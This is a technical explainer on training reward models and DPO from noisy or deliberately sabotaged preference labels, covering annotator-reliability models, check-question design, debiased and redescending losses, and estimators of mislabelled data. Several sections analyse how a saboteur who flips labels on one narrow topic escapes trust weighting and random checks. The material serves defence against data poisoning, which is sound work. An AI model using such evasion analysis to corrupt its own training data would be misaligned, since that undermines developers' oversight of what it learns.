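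1. Start from a guess at the true labels, usually the majority vote.
2. Estimate each confusion matrix by counting how often the annotator gave each answer for each presumed truth.
3. Recompute the probability of each possible truth for every comparison, multiplying the matrix entries for the answers that annotators gave by the overall frequency of that truth.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities as fractional counts, until the estimates settle.

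Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and before they vote, A and B are equally likely to be better. If the 90% annotator says A and the others say B, the weight for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and the weight for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The method gives A a probability of 80%, although B won the vote.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply this method to language-model training, with "tie" as a third possible true label. They drop comparisons that come out as ties and give the rest a weight in the DPO loss that grows with agreement among reliable annotators. If all annotators are equally reliable and the scaling constant is 1, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51, more than half as much.

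Counting unknowns shows how many labels the method needs. With two possible truths, each annotator's matrix has two free numbers, and the true frequency of A adds one more. Two annotators therefore give five unknowns but only three independent frequencies in the joint table of their answers, while three annotators give seven of each. *InstanT* (2023) states the general condition that three *informative* labels per item are necessary and sufficient, where a label with two possible values is informative if its accuracy is above or below 50%. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) does not assume that labels are informative, and its requirement is stricter. Most preference datasets have one label per comparison, so they fail both conditions.

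Even with three labels per item, a second solution fits the data equally well, with every true label flipped and good annotators treated as bad ones and vice versa. Analysts choose between the two by assuming that most annotators do better than chance.

### Trusting, ignoring or inverting an annotator

As with a known flip rate above one half, the labels of an annotator who is nearly always wrong become useful once reversed. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, build this into the Bradley–Terry model with a trust value αₖ for each annotator k:

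P(k prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(αₖ · (r(y₁) − r(y₂))).

A positive αₖ means that the model trusts the annotator, a value near zero that it ignores them, and a negative value that it inverts their labels. Their method, TTP, learns the trust values together with the reward:

1. Give everyone the same small positive trust and set all rewards to zero.
2. Update the reward model on a batch of labels, with less weight for annotators whose trust is close to zero.
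3. Hold the rewards fixed and update the trust values. An annotator's trust rises if their labels agree with the current rewards and falls if they oppose them.
4. Rescale the trust values so that the largest has size 1, and return to step 2.

TTP starts with equal trust in every annotator, so its first update is effectively a majority vote. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The data therefore fit both versions equally well, and the first update strongly influences which one TTP finds. In simulations, TTP found the correct version in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one adversary, and the reversed version in all 200 runs with one reliable annotator and three adversaries. Starting from large random rewards instead of zeros cut the success rate in the first case to 36%.

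Hosseini and colleagues prove that the data determine the rewards and the rescaled trust values, except for this sign and an added constant, under two conditions. Comparisons must link all the items into one network, and annotators must be linked by shared comparisons between items with different rewards. Without shared comparisons, an annotator with high trust who compares items with small reward differences looks the same as one with low trust who compares items with large differences.

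The experiments tested TTP on simulated robots, not on language models. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, with one adversary among four annotators, TTP succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. The standard method, which trusts all annotators equally, stayed near zero. No two annotators labelled the same comparison, so the theorem does not apply to this result.

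TTP is much weaker against part-time sabotage. When the adversary reversed only a quarter or half of its labels, TTP's trust in it settled near zero or slightly above, so the model ignored its labels but did not invert them. TTP handles narrowly targeted sabotage even worse. Suppose an annotator reverses their labels on one topic that makes up 1% of their work, labels honestly on everything else, and every reward difference is 1. Their labels favour the better answer 72.6% of the time instead of 73.1%, and the best-fitting trust value is 0.98. The attack barely changes this value because it is averaged over all the annotator's work. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) instead gives each annotator several flip rates, one for each kind of pair. Such a model can represent the saboteur, but only if it has enough labels on the target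 topic to estimate the flip rate there.

### How many check questions would catch a saboteur

Check questions are comparisons with known answers, mixed in with the ordinary work. Suppose an honest annotator gets 25% of them wrong. On 40 questions, that annotator would make 10 errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 2.7, so anywhere from about 7 to 13 errors would be unsurprising.

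Suppose two annotators each mislabel 25% of questions by mistake, but one also deliberately reverses every label they would have given on a topic that accounts for 1% of questions. That annotator's error rate on the topic is 75%. On a test of 40 random questions, the reversals raise the expected number of errors only from 10 to 10.2, and there is a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) that no question touches the topic, so no pass mark can reliably separate the two annotators.

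Questions on the topic itself work far better. A nine-question check that flags anyone with five or more wrong answers catches 95.1% of such saboteurs and wrongly flags 4.9% of honest annotators. With 19 questions and a threshold of ten wrong answers, both error rates fall below 1%.

| Questions on the topic | Flag at | Saboteurs caught | Honest annotators flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 errors | 92.9% | 7.1% |
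| 9 | 5 errors | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| 19 | 10 errors | 99.1% | 0.9% |

It is hard to know which topic to check. Random sampling would need about 900 questions to yield nine on a topic that makes up 1% of them, and asking nine questions on each of 100 topics also takes 900 per annotator. Checking that many topics would also produce false alarms, because the nine-question rule would flag each honest annotator on about five of the 100. It is better to use the ordinary labels to find topics on which an annotator disagrees with everyone else, and to ask the check questions on those topics.

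Easier questions also help. If honest annotators get only 5% wrong and the saboteur 95%, three questions with a threshold of two errors keep both error rates under 1%. But easy questions are easier to recognise as tests, and a saboteur who recognises them will answer correctly. A saboteur who reverses only half of the labels on the topic has a 50% error rate there, and catching them about as reliably as the nine-question rule takes roughly 40 questions on that topic.

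### The cost of deleting sincere dissent

A filter that removes annotators for disagreeing with the majority will mostly remove honest people. If 1% of annotators are saboteurs on some topic and 10% sincerely hold the minority view, a filter that drops everyone who consistently opposes the majority will remove ten honest annotators for each saboteur.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested common filters on two datasets with known spammers, people who had failed separate quality checks (19 of 123 annotators in one dataset and 40 of 207 in the other). Once a filter removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average label moved away from the average of the honest annotators. Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and the detectable minority tended to repeat one answer. The filters were designed on the assumption that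 spam is erratic, so they often removed people with unusual opinions instead. The study tested spam rather than sabotage, but a saboteur who takes care to look normal should be even harder to find with these filters.

Deleting the labels of annotators who disagree with the majority changes what the model learns. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), 90% of users slightly prefer the second of two answers (reward 1 against 0.5), and 10% find it offensive (−10 against 0.5). The first answer has the higher average reward, 0.5 against −0.1, but even before any filtering, 56% of preference labels favour the second. Deleting the minority's labels as suspected attacks raises that share to 62%, and inverting them raises it to 66%. Hosseini and colleagues themselves warn that inversion makes sense only if all the annotators share one underlying goal.

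Developers do discard disputed data. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out comparisons with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them for their analysis. Keeping every label does not solve the problem either, because the reward models they trained on all the individual labels were still about as decisive on disputed comparisons as on agreed ones.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate true label for each group of annotators and treats someone as unreliable only for departing from their own group. In simulations with an 80–20 split between two groups, its reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used model that assumes one true label per item for everybody. However, the data collector has to know who belongs to which group, and saboteurs who register as a separate group would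 receive their own "true" labels. Group structure therefore protects honest minorities only if the attacker cannot choose the groups, and the collector still has to base any decision to remove an annotator on wrong answers to factual questions, suspicious timing or signs of coordination.

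## Correcting the training loss for random label flips

When each label is flipped at random with the same known probability η, a small change to the training loss cancels the effect of the flips on average. The change works for reward models and for DPO, but it makes training noisier, and setting η too high can give worse results than leaving the loss unchanged. It makes sense to check first whether training with the unchanged loss would be good enough.

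### When plain training copes

Plain DPO can learn the right ordering even when many labels are wrong. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, work out when this happens. They represent each prompt by its embedding, the vector that the network computes just before it produces an answer. In their model, prompts come in two groups that call for opposite answers, and the embeddings of each group cluster around a direction of their own. The outcome depends on how tightly the groups cluster (the concentration k) and on the angle between the two directions. The analysis covers a limited number of training steps, as in real fine-tuning. For tight and well-separated groups, the model orders at most a share

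c · exp(−Dk²/(5(2 + k)))

of new comparisons wrongly, where D is the number of entries in the embedding and c is a constant. This holds at any flip rate below one half minus a margin that shrinks as √(log n/n). In simulations with D = 512, Im and Li varied k from 1/8 to 2, which takes the exponent from −0.75 to −102. The bound promises very little at the loose end and practically no errors at the tight end. Looser groups also need more data, at least in proportion to 1/(k²(1 − 2η)²). At η = 0.4 that is 25 times as many comparisons as with clean labels.

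Im and Li then fine-tuned Llama models on pairs of answers that express or reject some behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated more flipped labels on a behaviour whose two groups had average embeddings 18.3 apart than on one whose groups were 5.1 apart. This distance depends on the model as well as the data. For the harder behaviour, it was 3.3 in a smaller model, which tolerated flips worst, and 7.2 in an instruction-tuned model, which tolerated them best. A developer can measure the distance before training.

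The flip rate η should count only errors beyond what the Bradley–Terry model predicts, such as an annotator clicking the wrong button on an obvious choice. It should not count the 33.6% of labels that randomness changed in the scaling study by Aouad and colleagues, because those labels were Bradley–Terry draws, which the logistic loss already allows for. For a comparison with a true preference of 70%, entering η = 0.336 into a correction would give (0.7 − 0.336)/(1 − 0.672) = 111%. For the same reason, although true reward in that study still grew roughly as the square root of log n, this is not stronger evidence that training tolerates corrupted labels.

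### Deriving the debiased loss

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced the corrected loss for preference data and called the method robust DPO. Let ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) be the ordinary loss, and let z be the margin of the clean label. The stored label has margin z with probability 1 − η and margin −z with probability η. We want a loss L whose average over the flip equals the clean loss, whatever z is:

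(1 − η)L(z) + ηL(−z) = ℓ(z)
(1 − η)L(−z) + ηL(z) = ℓ(−z)

Multiplying the first line by 1 − η and the second by η, then subtracting, removes L(−z). Since (1 − η)² − η² = 1 − 2η, the result is

L(z) = [(1 − η)ℓ(z) − ηℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2η).

To prove that the average is right, substitute L back into the first line:

[(1 − η)²ℓ(z) − η(1 − η)ℓ(−z) + η(1 − η)ℓ(−z) − η²ℓ(z)] / (1 − 2η) = ℓ(z).

The middle terms cancel, and the remaining factor is (1 − 2η)/(1 − 2η) = 1.

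For example, take η = 0.2 and z = 2. The ordinary loss is 0.127 for the correct label and 2.127 for the reversed one. Debiasing changes these to −0.54 and 2.79. Their average, weighted by the probability of each label, is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 ≈ 0.127, which equals the clean loss.

The proof doesn't require ℓ to be logistic, so the same formula corrects a reward model's loss or the squared and hinge losses that some variants of DPO use. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) extends the formula to any number of classes. This version, called *backward correction*, multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix of flip probabilities.

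For the logistic loss, ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, and the formula simplifies to

L(z) = ℓ(z) − ηz/(1 − 2η).

The debiased loss is therefore the ordinary loss minus a fixed amount for each unit of margin. In their unified analysis, Zhou and colleagues reach the same loss by shifting and scaling the labels. They replace each label, coded as 1 or 0, with (label − η)/(1 − 2η), which at η = 0.2 turns 1 into 1.33 and 0 into −0.33. Averaged over the random flips, the new label equals the clean one.

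### Label smoothing and the three resting points

Label smoothing, which in this setting also goes by the name conservative DPO, looks similar. Its loss is

(1 − η)ℓ(z) + ηℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + ηz,

so it charges for margin where the debiased loss pays for it. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) shows that under symmetric noise, loss correction is label smoothing with a *negative* rate, which here is −η/(1 − 2η), or −1/3 at η = 0.2.

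The robust DPO loss and the label-smoothing loss are easy to confuse. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes the robust DPO loss with a plus sign and no division, which is the smoothing formula. In TRL, a widely used training library, the flip rate for the robust loss goes into a setting named "label_smoothing", as Zhou and colleagues describe.

Suppose honest annotators would prefer answer A 90% of the time and the flip rate is η = 0.2. The stored labels favour A in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. With unlimited data, plain DPO converges to 74%. Smoothing in effect applies the flips a second time and converges to 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 64%. The debiased loss converges to (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 90%.

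| Loss | Added to ℓ(z) | Gradient weight of a comparison | Fitted preference | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | nothing | σ(−z) | 74% | 1.05 |
| Label smoothing | +0.2z | σ(−z) − 0.20 | 64% | 0.59 |
| Debiased | −0.33z | σ(−z) + 0.33 | 90% | 2.20 |

All three keep the ranking. If the true preference is p, plain DPO converges to ½ + (1 − 2η)(p − ½), smoothing to ½ + (1 − 2η)²(p − ½) and the debiased loss to p. Each of these rises with p and equals one half when p does, so the better answer stays ahead whenever η is below one half. (This assumes a model flexible enough to fit each kind of comparison. In a linear model all comparisons share the same weights, and squeezing some margins more than others can also tilt the weights.)

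A developer who only wants to know which answer is better may therefore need no correction. But policy training also uses the size of the reward difference, because it weighs reward against the KL penalty. At η = 0.2, plain DPO can never fit a margin above log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Preferences of 90% and 99.9% have true margins of 2.2 and 6.9, but plain DPO fits 1.05 and 1.38. Lowering β cannot undo this shrinkage, because the larger margin shrinks far more than the smaller one.

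### Variance and memorization

Flips give the debiased loss of a single comparison a standard deviation of |z|√(η(1 − η))/(1 − 2η). In the example with z = 2 this is 1.33, ten times the average loss of 0.127, and at η = 0.4 it would be 4.9. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that dropping the division by 1 − 2η keeps the variance bounded without changing the best fit, but it also shrinks the useful signal by the same factor. Either way, the error of the fitted parameters grows as 1/(1 − 2η), so the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². That is 2.8 times as many as with clean labels at η = 0.2, and 25 times as many at η = 0.4.

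The bonus for margin also leaves the loss without a lower bound. At η = 0.2, the loss is −0.54 for a margin of 2, −1.66 for 5 and −3.33 for 10. This does little harm in a linear model with varied data, because raising the margin on one comparison lowers it on others. A large network can memorize individual comparisons and raise the margin of every label, including the reversed ones. Under plain DPO, the gradient with respect to a memorized label's margin shrinks to zero as the margin grows. Under the debiased loss at η = 0.2, its magnitude never drops below 0.33, so training keeps raising the margin. With smoothing at the same η, the gradient changes sign at a margin of 1.39, which limits how far memorization can raise the margin.

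*SIGUA* (2018) had already reported this problem in ordinary classification, where backward correction drives the loss of flexible networks below zero and makes them overfit. It considers capping the loss at zero. Capping each comparison separately would undo most of the correction here, since it would stop the 90% example at a margin of 0.97, a predicted probability of 72%. Monitoring the average debiased loss is safer. The clean loss cannot be negative, so an average well below zero means the network is memorizing labels. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) shows that when a network memorizes an example that occurs only a few times, label smoothing can generalize better than loss correction. This case is common in preference data, which usually have one label per comparison.

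*Forward correction* avoids the negative values. It leaves the labels unchanged and applies the noise to the model's prediction, fitting η + (1 − 2η)σ(z) to the stored labels, much as Christiano and colleagues did with their 10% of random answers. It also converges to 90% in the example. Toner (2023), in *Label Noise*, notes that forward correction can still overfit a finite dataset and proposes a minimum for the training loss. At η = 0.2, even a perfect model of completely one-sided preferences has an average loss of 0.50 on noisy labels, so a training loss below that is a sign of memorization.

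### When the flip rate is wrong

Outside privacy applications, η is an estimate. Keep the true preference at 90% and the true flip rate at 20%, so that 74% of stored labels favour A, and let the developer enter some other rate:

| Rate entered | Fitted preference | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 15% | 84% | 1.68 |
| 20% (correct) | 90% | 2.20 |
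| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 26% or more | 100% | no finite value |

Entering a flip rate five percentage points too low reduces the margin by only 0.52, whereas entering one five points too high increases it by 1.69. At 26% or above, the entered rate is high enough to explain every label that favours B as a flip, so the margin grows until something else limits it. A developer who is unsure of the flip rate should therefore choose a low value.

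The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on η. If 93% of labels agree on some large group of similar comparisons, a flip rate common to the whole dataset cannot exceed 7%. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a weaker guide to η, because it depends only on the sign of each margin, and with enough data every rate in the table gives the same sign. Chowdhury and colleagues nevertheless used held-out accuracy to choose η for HH-RLHF. They tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and found that 0.1 worked best, but this does not show that 10% of the labels are wrong.

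*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports simulations in which the debiased loss did worse than plain DPO on clean labels. The error of the fitted weights, relative to their true size, was 0.445 for the debiased loss and 0.162 for plain DPO. With 10–40% of labels flipped at random, the debiased loss did better, at 0.406 against 0.632. The angle between the fitted and true weights was the same for both methods, so the correction improved the scale of the weights but not their direction. When flips depended on a feature of the comparison, the angle was about 50% larger and again nearly the same for both methods. The debiased loss assumes a single flip rate, so it cannot correct a bias towards, say, longer answers.

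### Results on language models

The original experiments, from 2024, used small models and heavy noise. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, then reversed 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with the debiased loss, 0.88 with plain DPO and 0.83 with smoothing. When they instead trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning, debiasing still scored highest (0.94), but smoothing (0.87) beat plain training (0.78).

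Zhou and colleagues tested the loss on 1,697 synthetic comparisons about financial risk. At a flip rate of 38%, answers from the debiased model beat those of the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 60.4% for plain DPO. The standard deviations over five runs were 5.6 and 3.0 points, so the advantage is uncertain.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* ran a more informative test. It fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 comparisons and gave both corrections the true flip rate. A reward model compared the answers with those of a model trained with DPO on unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means no loss of quality.

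| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Label smoothing | Debiased | Share of the loss recovered by debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 85% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 59% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 35% |

Plain DPO preserves the ranking in theory, but the quality of the model's answers still falls by about four points at a flip rate of only 10%. Debiasing recovers less as noise rises, which is consistent with its need for more data at higher flip rates. At 30% flips, 19,852 comparisons are equivalent to only about 3,200 clean ones. Smoothing did worse than no correction at every flip rate, as the lower margin at which its loss is minimized would suggest.

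### The proved rate of learning

Chowdhury and colleagues also bounded the *suboptimality gap*, the expected true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned one. For log-linear policies and a known η, their bound has the order

√κ/(γβ(1 − 2η)) · √(d/n) + √κ · (d/n)^(1/4).

Here κ measures the spread of features under other policies relative to their spread under the reference policy, and is large when coverage is poor. The second term dominates in large datasets, because cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many comparisons. This term disappears if the data cover every direction in feature space.

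The slow term came from the proof, which compared the measured coverage with the true coverage by adding a small constant λ to every direction. This contributes an error proportional to √λ. Chowdhury and colleagues needed λ to be about √(d/n), which gives the fourth root. Zhou and colleagues showed that about d/n is enough, apart from a logarithmic factor. This improves the general rate for the same loss from n^(−1/4) to n^(−1/2), so reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 times the data. The improvement applies to random flips, but the same loss still has a bias floor under strong contamination.

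## Choosing a loss that limits the pull of a wrong label

The debiased loss needs a known flip rate, and it gives labels that the model confidently contradicts even more influence than plain DPO does. When the flip rate is unknown, or when wrong labels cluster on particular comparisons, a developer can instead choose a loss that gives little influence to labels the model confidently contradicts.

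### How far one label moves the model

The model gives a stored label probability p = σ(z), where z is the label's margin. The label's *pull* is −dL/dz, the rate at which its loss L falls as the margin rises. Since dp/dz = p(1 − p), the DPO loss −log p has a pull of 1 − p. This is the gradient weight σ(−z), so a wrong label's pull is strongest once the model has learned to give it a low probability.

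In a linear model, training settles where the pulls, each multiplied by its feature difference v, cancel out. Adding a small share ε of bad comparisons moves the fitted parameter by about

ε · H⁻¹ · (pull × v),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Robust statistics calls the factor after ε the *influence* of the bad comparisons. A loss is *redescending* if the pull, and with it the influence, falls to zero as p approaches zero.

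Suppose a reward depends on one feature whose true weight is 1. The answers differ by 1 on this feature in 950 comparisons and by 5 in another 50. Honest annotators pick the better answer 73.1% of the time in the first group and 99.3% of the time in the second, but an attacker reverses all 50 labels in the second group. Logistic regression then fits a weight of 0.18. At the true weight, almost every reversed label has a pull of 0.993, which is multiplied by the feature difference of 5.

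### The square loss on probabilities

*Square χPO*, by Zhou and colleagues, replaces the log loss with (1 − p)², a formula that weather forecasters know as the Brier score. The log loss has no upper limit, while the square loss cannot exceed 1. Its pull is

2(1 − p) · p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)²,

which goes to zero at both ends. In the example, the square loss fits a weight of 0.94.

The square loss still fits the proportions in honest labels. If 99% of labels on a comparison favour A and the model predicts 99%, each majority label pulls with strength 0.0002 and each minority label with strength 0.0196. A minority label pulls 99 times as hard, but there are 99 majority labels for each minority label, so the pulls cancel and the prediction stays at 99%.

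In a group of comparisons with identical features, the square loss gives no more protection than logistic regression, because both fit the observed share of labels. An attacker who lowers the majority label's share from 73.1% to 68.1% gets the same result under either loss. The square loss helps only when other comparisons constrain the same weights and conflict with the reversed labels.

The squared loss also works well with a known flip rate. Zhou and colleagues correct for the flip rate by rescaling the labels before taking the square, much as in the debiased loss. A label's pull still vanishes as the margin grows large in either direction, so this version avoids the constant reward for extra margin that makes the debiased log loss prone to memorization. Their policy guarantee for label corruption depends on this loss being bounded.

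### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, start from the fact that DPO minimizes a KL divergence between the data and the model. They replace it with a member of the Hölder family of divergences, the density power divergence, which uses powers of p where KL uses its logarithm. (*α-DPO* makes a similar change of divergence for image generators trained on noisy preferences.) The loss in their published code, *HolderDPO* (2025), is

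L = −(1 + a)pᵃ + a·pᵃ⁺¹,

where the exponent a is a setting that the paper calls γ. Differentiating with respect to p and multiplying by p(1 − p) gives a pull of

a(1 + a) · pᵃ(1 − p)².

At a = 1 the loss is −2p + p² = (1 − p)² − 1. This is the square loss minus a constant, so both have the same pull, 2p(1 − p)², and both redescend.

The default is a = 2, which gives a loss of 2p³ − 3p² and a pull of 6p²(1 − p)². Because the pull is the same at p and 1 − p, a label for A and a label against it pull equally hard, whatever the fitted probability. If 70% of labels favour A, their combined pull therefore always exceeds that of the other 30%, and the fitted probability of A moves towards 100%, whereas under the square loss it would settle at 70%.

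The difference arises because the code approximates the divergence's integral of pᵃ⁺¹ over possible data with an average over the observed labels. Summing over both possible labels of each comparison instead gives 2(1 − p)² − 1 at a = 1 and 3(1 − p)² − 1 at a = 2. Both are the square loss again. Fujisawa and colleagues call their approximation coarse and list it as a limitation.

The guarantee concerns the influence of a very small share of flipped labels. It assumes that the true model lies within the class being trained and that, near this model, the average of pᵃ over flipped labels is close to zero. Flipped near-ties don't satisfy the second assumption because they have p ≈ 0.5.

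In the experiments, Hölder-DPO did better than the alternatives at high noise. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model was trained on OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, with 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 chose the model's answers over the dataset's own preferred answers 63.1% of the time when the model was trained with Hölder-DPO, 60.6% with Dr. DPO (another robust variant), 58.0% with plain DPO and 57.4% with the debiased loss. The methods ranked in the same order with a 12-billion-parameter model.

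### Symmetric losses

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, propose SymPO, which uses any loss with ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = C for some constant C. Under random flips at rate η, the average loss is

(1 − η)ℓ(z) + ηℓ(−z) = (1 − 2η)ℓ(z) + ηC.

If a loss's values at p and 1 − p add up to a constant, flips only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the best fit is the same as on clean labels and can be found without knowing the flip rate η. The main examples are the sigmoid loss, ℓ = 1 − p, with pull p(1 − p), and the ramp loss, which falls linearly between margins of −1 and 1 and is flat elsewhere. The default Hölder-DPO loss, 2p³ − 3p², also qualifies because its values at p and 1 − p add up to −1.

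Nishimori and colleagues prove that the reward minimizing the expected loss puts every pair of answers in the right order, and that a policy trained on such a reward beats the reference policy. The proof assumes that

- annotators prefer the truly better answer more than half the time;
- every possible pair of answers can occur in the data;
- the reference policy gives every answer some probability, and not all answers are equally good.

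With unlimited data, the theorem guarantees improvement over the reference policy, but not the best achievable policy. It also covers plain DPO, because the ordering result holds for every *classification-calibrated* loss, including the logistic loss that DPO uses, and random flips at rates below one half never change which answer has the majority. Any advantage SymPO has over DPO must therefore come from finite data or from models too limited to fit every comparison.

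Symmetric losses do not recover the size of a reward difference. Whenever most labels favour one answer, the average loss on that comparison keeps falling as the margin grows, so a 55% preference and a 99% preference both push the margin towards infinity. In practice, limited training and shared parameters keep margins finite, but the reward differences weighed against the KL penalty then depend partly on when training stopped.

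Nishimori and colleagues first tested reward models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. The figures are the percentages of test pairs that the models ordered correctly.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |
| Unhinged, 1 − z | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |

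The unhinged loss is symmetric but has a constant pull of 1, and it did far worse than the sigmoid and ramp losses.

The gains on language models were smaller. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of machine-judged answers, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the model's answers with reference answers. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered the win rate from 60.3% to 55.5% for DPO and from 63.3% to 60.7% for the sigmoid loss. The sigmoid loss therefore led by 5.2 points with the added flips, but it already led by 3.0 points without them. The debiased loss, which received the true flip rate, reached 55.2%. On HH-RLHF with 40% flips, the sigmoid loss led DPO by 2.5 points.

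### Winsorizing

Winsorizing limits extreme values instead of changing the loss everywhere. In *CompassDPO*, first called wDPO, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) *soft-winsorize* the highest losses in each batch, which means they shrink the part above an adaptive threshold. After a warm-up period, they also mix losses for a limited number of comparisons that conflict with the preference direction learned so far, to weaken the conflicting part of the update.

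Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 2 and a tenth of any excess counts. A label with p = 0.01 has a DPO loss of 4.61, which becomes 2 + 0.1 × 2.61 = 2.26, and its pull falls from 0.99 to 0.099. Shrinking the excess by a constant factor bounds the pull more tightly but does not make it redescend. A hard cap at 2 would cut the pull to zero for every label with a loss above 2, including correct labels on difficult comparisons. Liu and colleagues chose the soft form to keep useful gradients from those comparisons. The method assumes that the margins are already informative when the warm-up ends. Liu and colleagues report a win rate of 90.2% on PKU-SafeRLHF and improvements over DPO and its variants on four models, especially when extra labels were flipped.

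### Which losses redescend

| Loss | Formula | Pull at p = 0.01 | Pull at p = 0.5 | Pull at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log p | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| IPO | (z − ½)² | 10.2 | 1.0 | −8.2 |
| Square loss; Hölder-DPO with a = 1 | (1 − p)² | 0.020 | 0.25 | 0.0002 |
| Hölder-DPO with a = 2 | 2p³ − 3p² | 0.0006 | 0.375 | 0.0006 |
| Sigmoid | 1 − p | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Ramp | ½ − z/2, kept between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

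Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies its pulls by the same constant, so the pulls are best compared along each row. The form of IPO given in *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) squares the distance between the margin and a target. Its pull grows without limit on contradicted labels and turns negative once the margin passes the target.

Fujisawa and colleagues state that no existing alignment method redescends and that theirs is the first that provably does. They compared DPO, IPO, label smoothing, the debiased loss and Dr. DPO, but did not examine the square loss or the sigmoid loss, which appeared in preference-learning papers in the same year. They are right that DPO, label smoothing and the debiased loss do not redescend, since at η = 0.2 the pulls of these losses approach 1, 0.8 and 1.33 as p goes to zero. IPO as defined above does not redescend either, but their table prints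 it with an extra sigmoid inside the square, and that version would redescend.

The claim fails for Dr. DPO, which *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced a year earlier. Its loss is −β′ log mean(p^(1/β′)), where β′ is a positive setting. Differentiating gives each label a pull proportional to p^(1/β′)(1 − p), which vanishes as p goes to zero. Yang and colleagues derive the same weighting. At β′ = 1, minimizing this loss over the whole dataset maximizes the average p, as the sigmoid loss does. The pull declines more slowly when β′ is large, and at β′ = 10 and p = 0.01 the factor p^(1/β′) is still 0.63.

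### Estimating how many labels are wrong, and which

After training, Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of mislabelled comparisons. The estimator of Fujisawa and colleagues simplifies to

1 − mean(p) · mean(pᵃ) / mean(pᵃ⁺¹).

If 20% of labels have p = 0 and the rest all have the same nonzero p, the formula returns exactly 20%. The method then flags that fraction of the dataset, starting with the lowest p.

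The main test reused the film-review task of Chowdhury and colleagues. Estimates were accurate when up to 20% of labels were flipped, but beyond that they were too low at the default exponent. The table below shows how the results varied with the exponent when 40% of labels were flipped. The last column is the estimated share times the precision, divided by 40%.

| Exponent a | Average reward | Estimated share | Flagged labels that were flipped | Flipped labels found |
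|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25.0% | 64.3% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 23.7% | 92.9% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 30.8% | 89.0% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41.2% | 83.3% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 43.8% | 78.6% | 86% |

The square loss (a = 1) did worst. An exponent of 6 came closest to the true share, but picking the exponent this way requires knowing that share.

Detection was nearly perfect on Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers. Wrong labels are easier to detect there than in real data because a model can learn to recognize GPT-4's style. The film-review test also made detection easier by leaving out near-ties. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves a limit on detection for Bradley–Terry labels. If a label is equally likely to be clean or reversed, any test based on that label alone has an error rate of at least 1/(1 + e^|z|), even when the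 true margin z is given. This minimum is 27% at a margin of 1 and 10% at a margin of 2.2.

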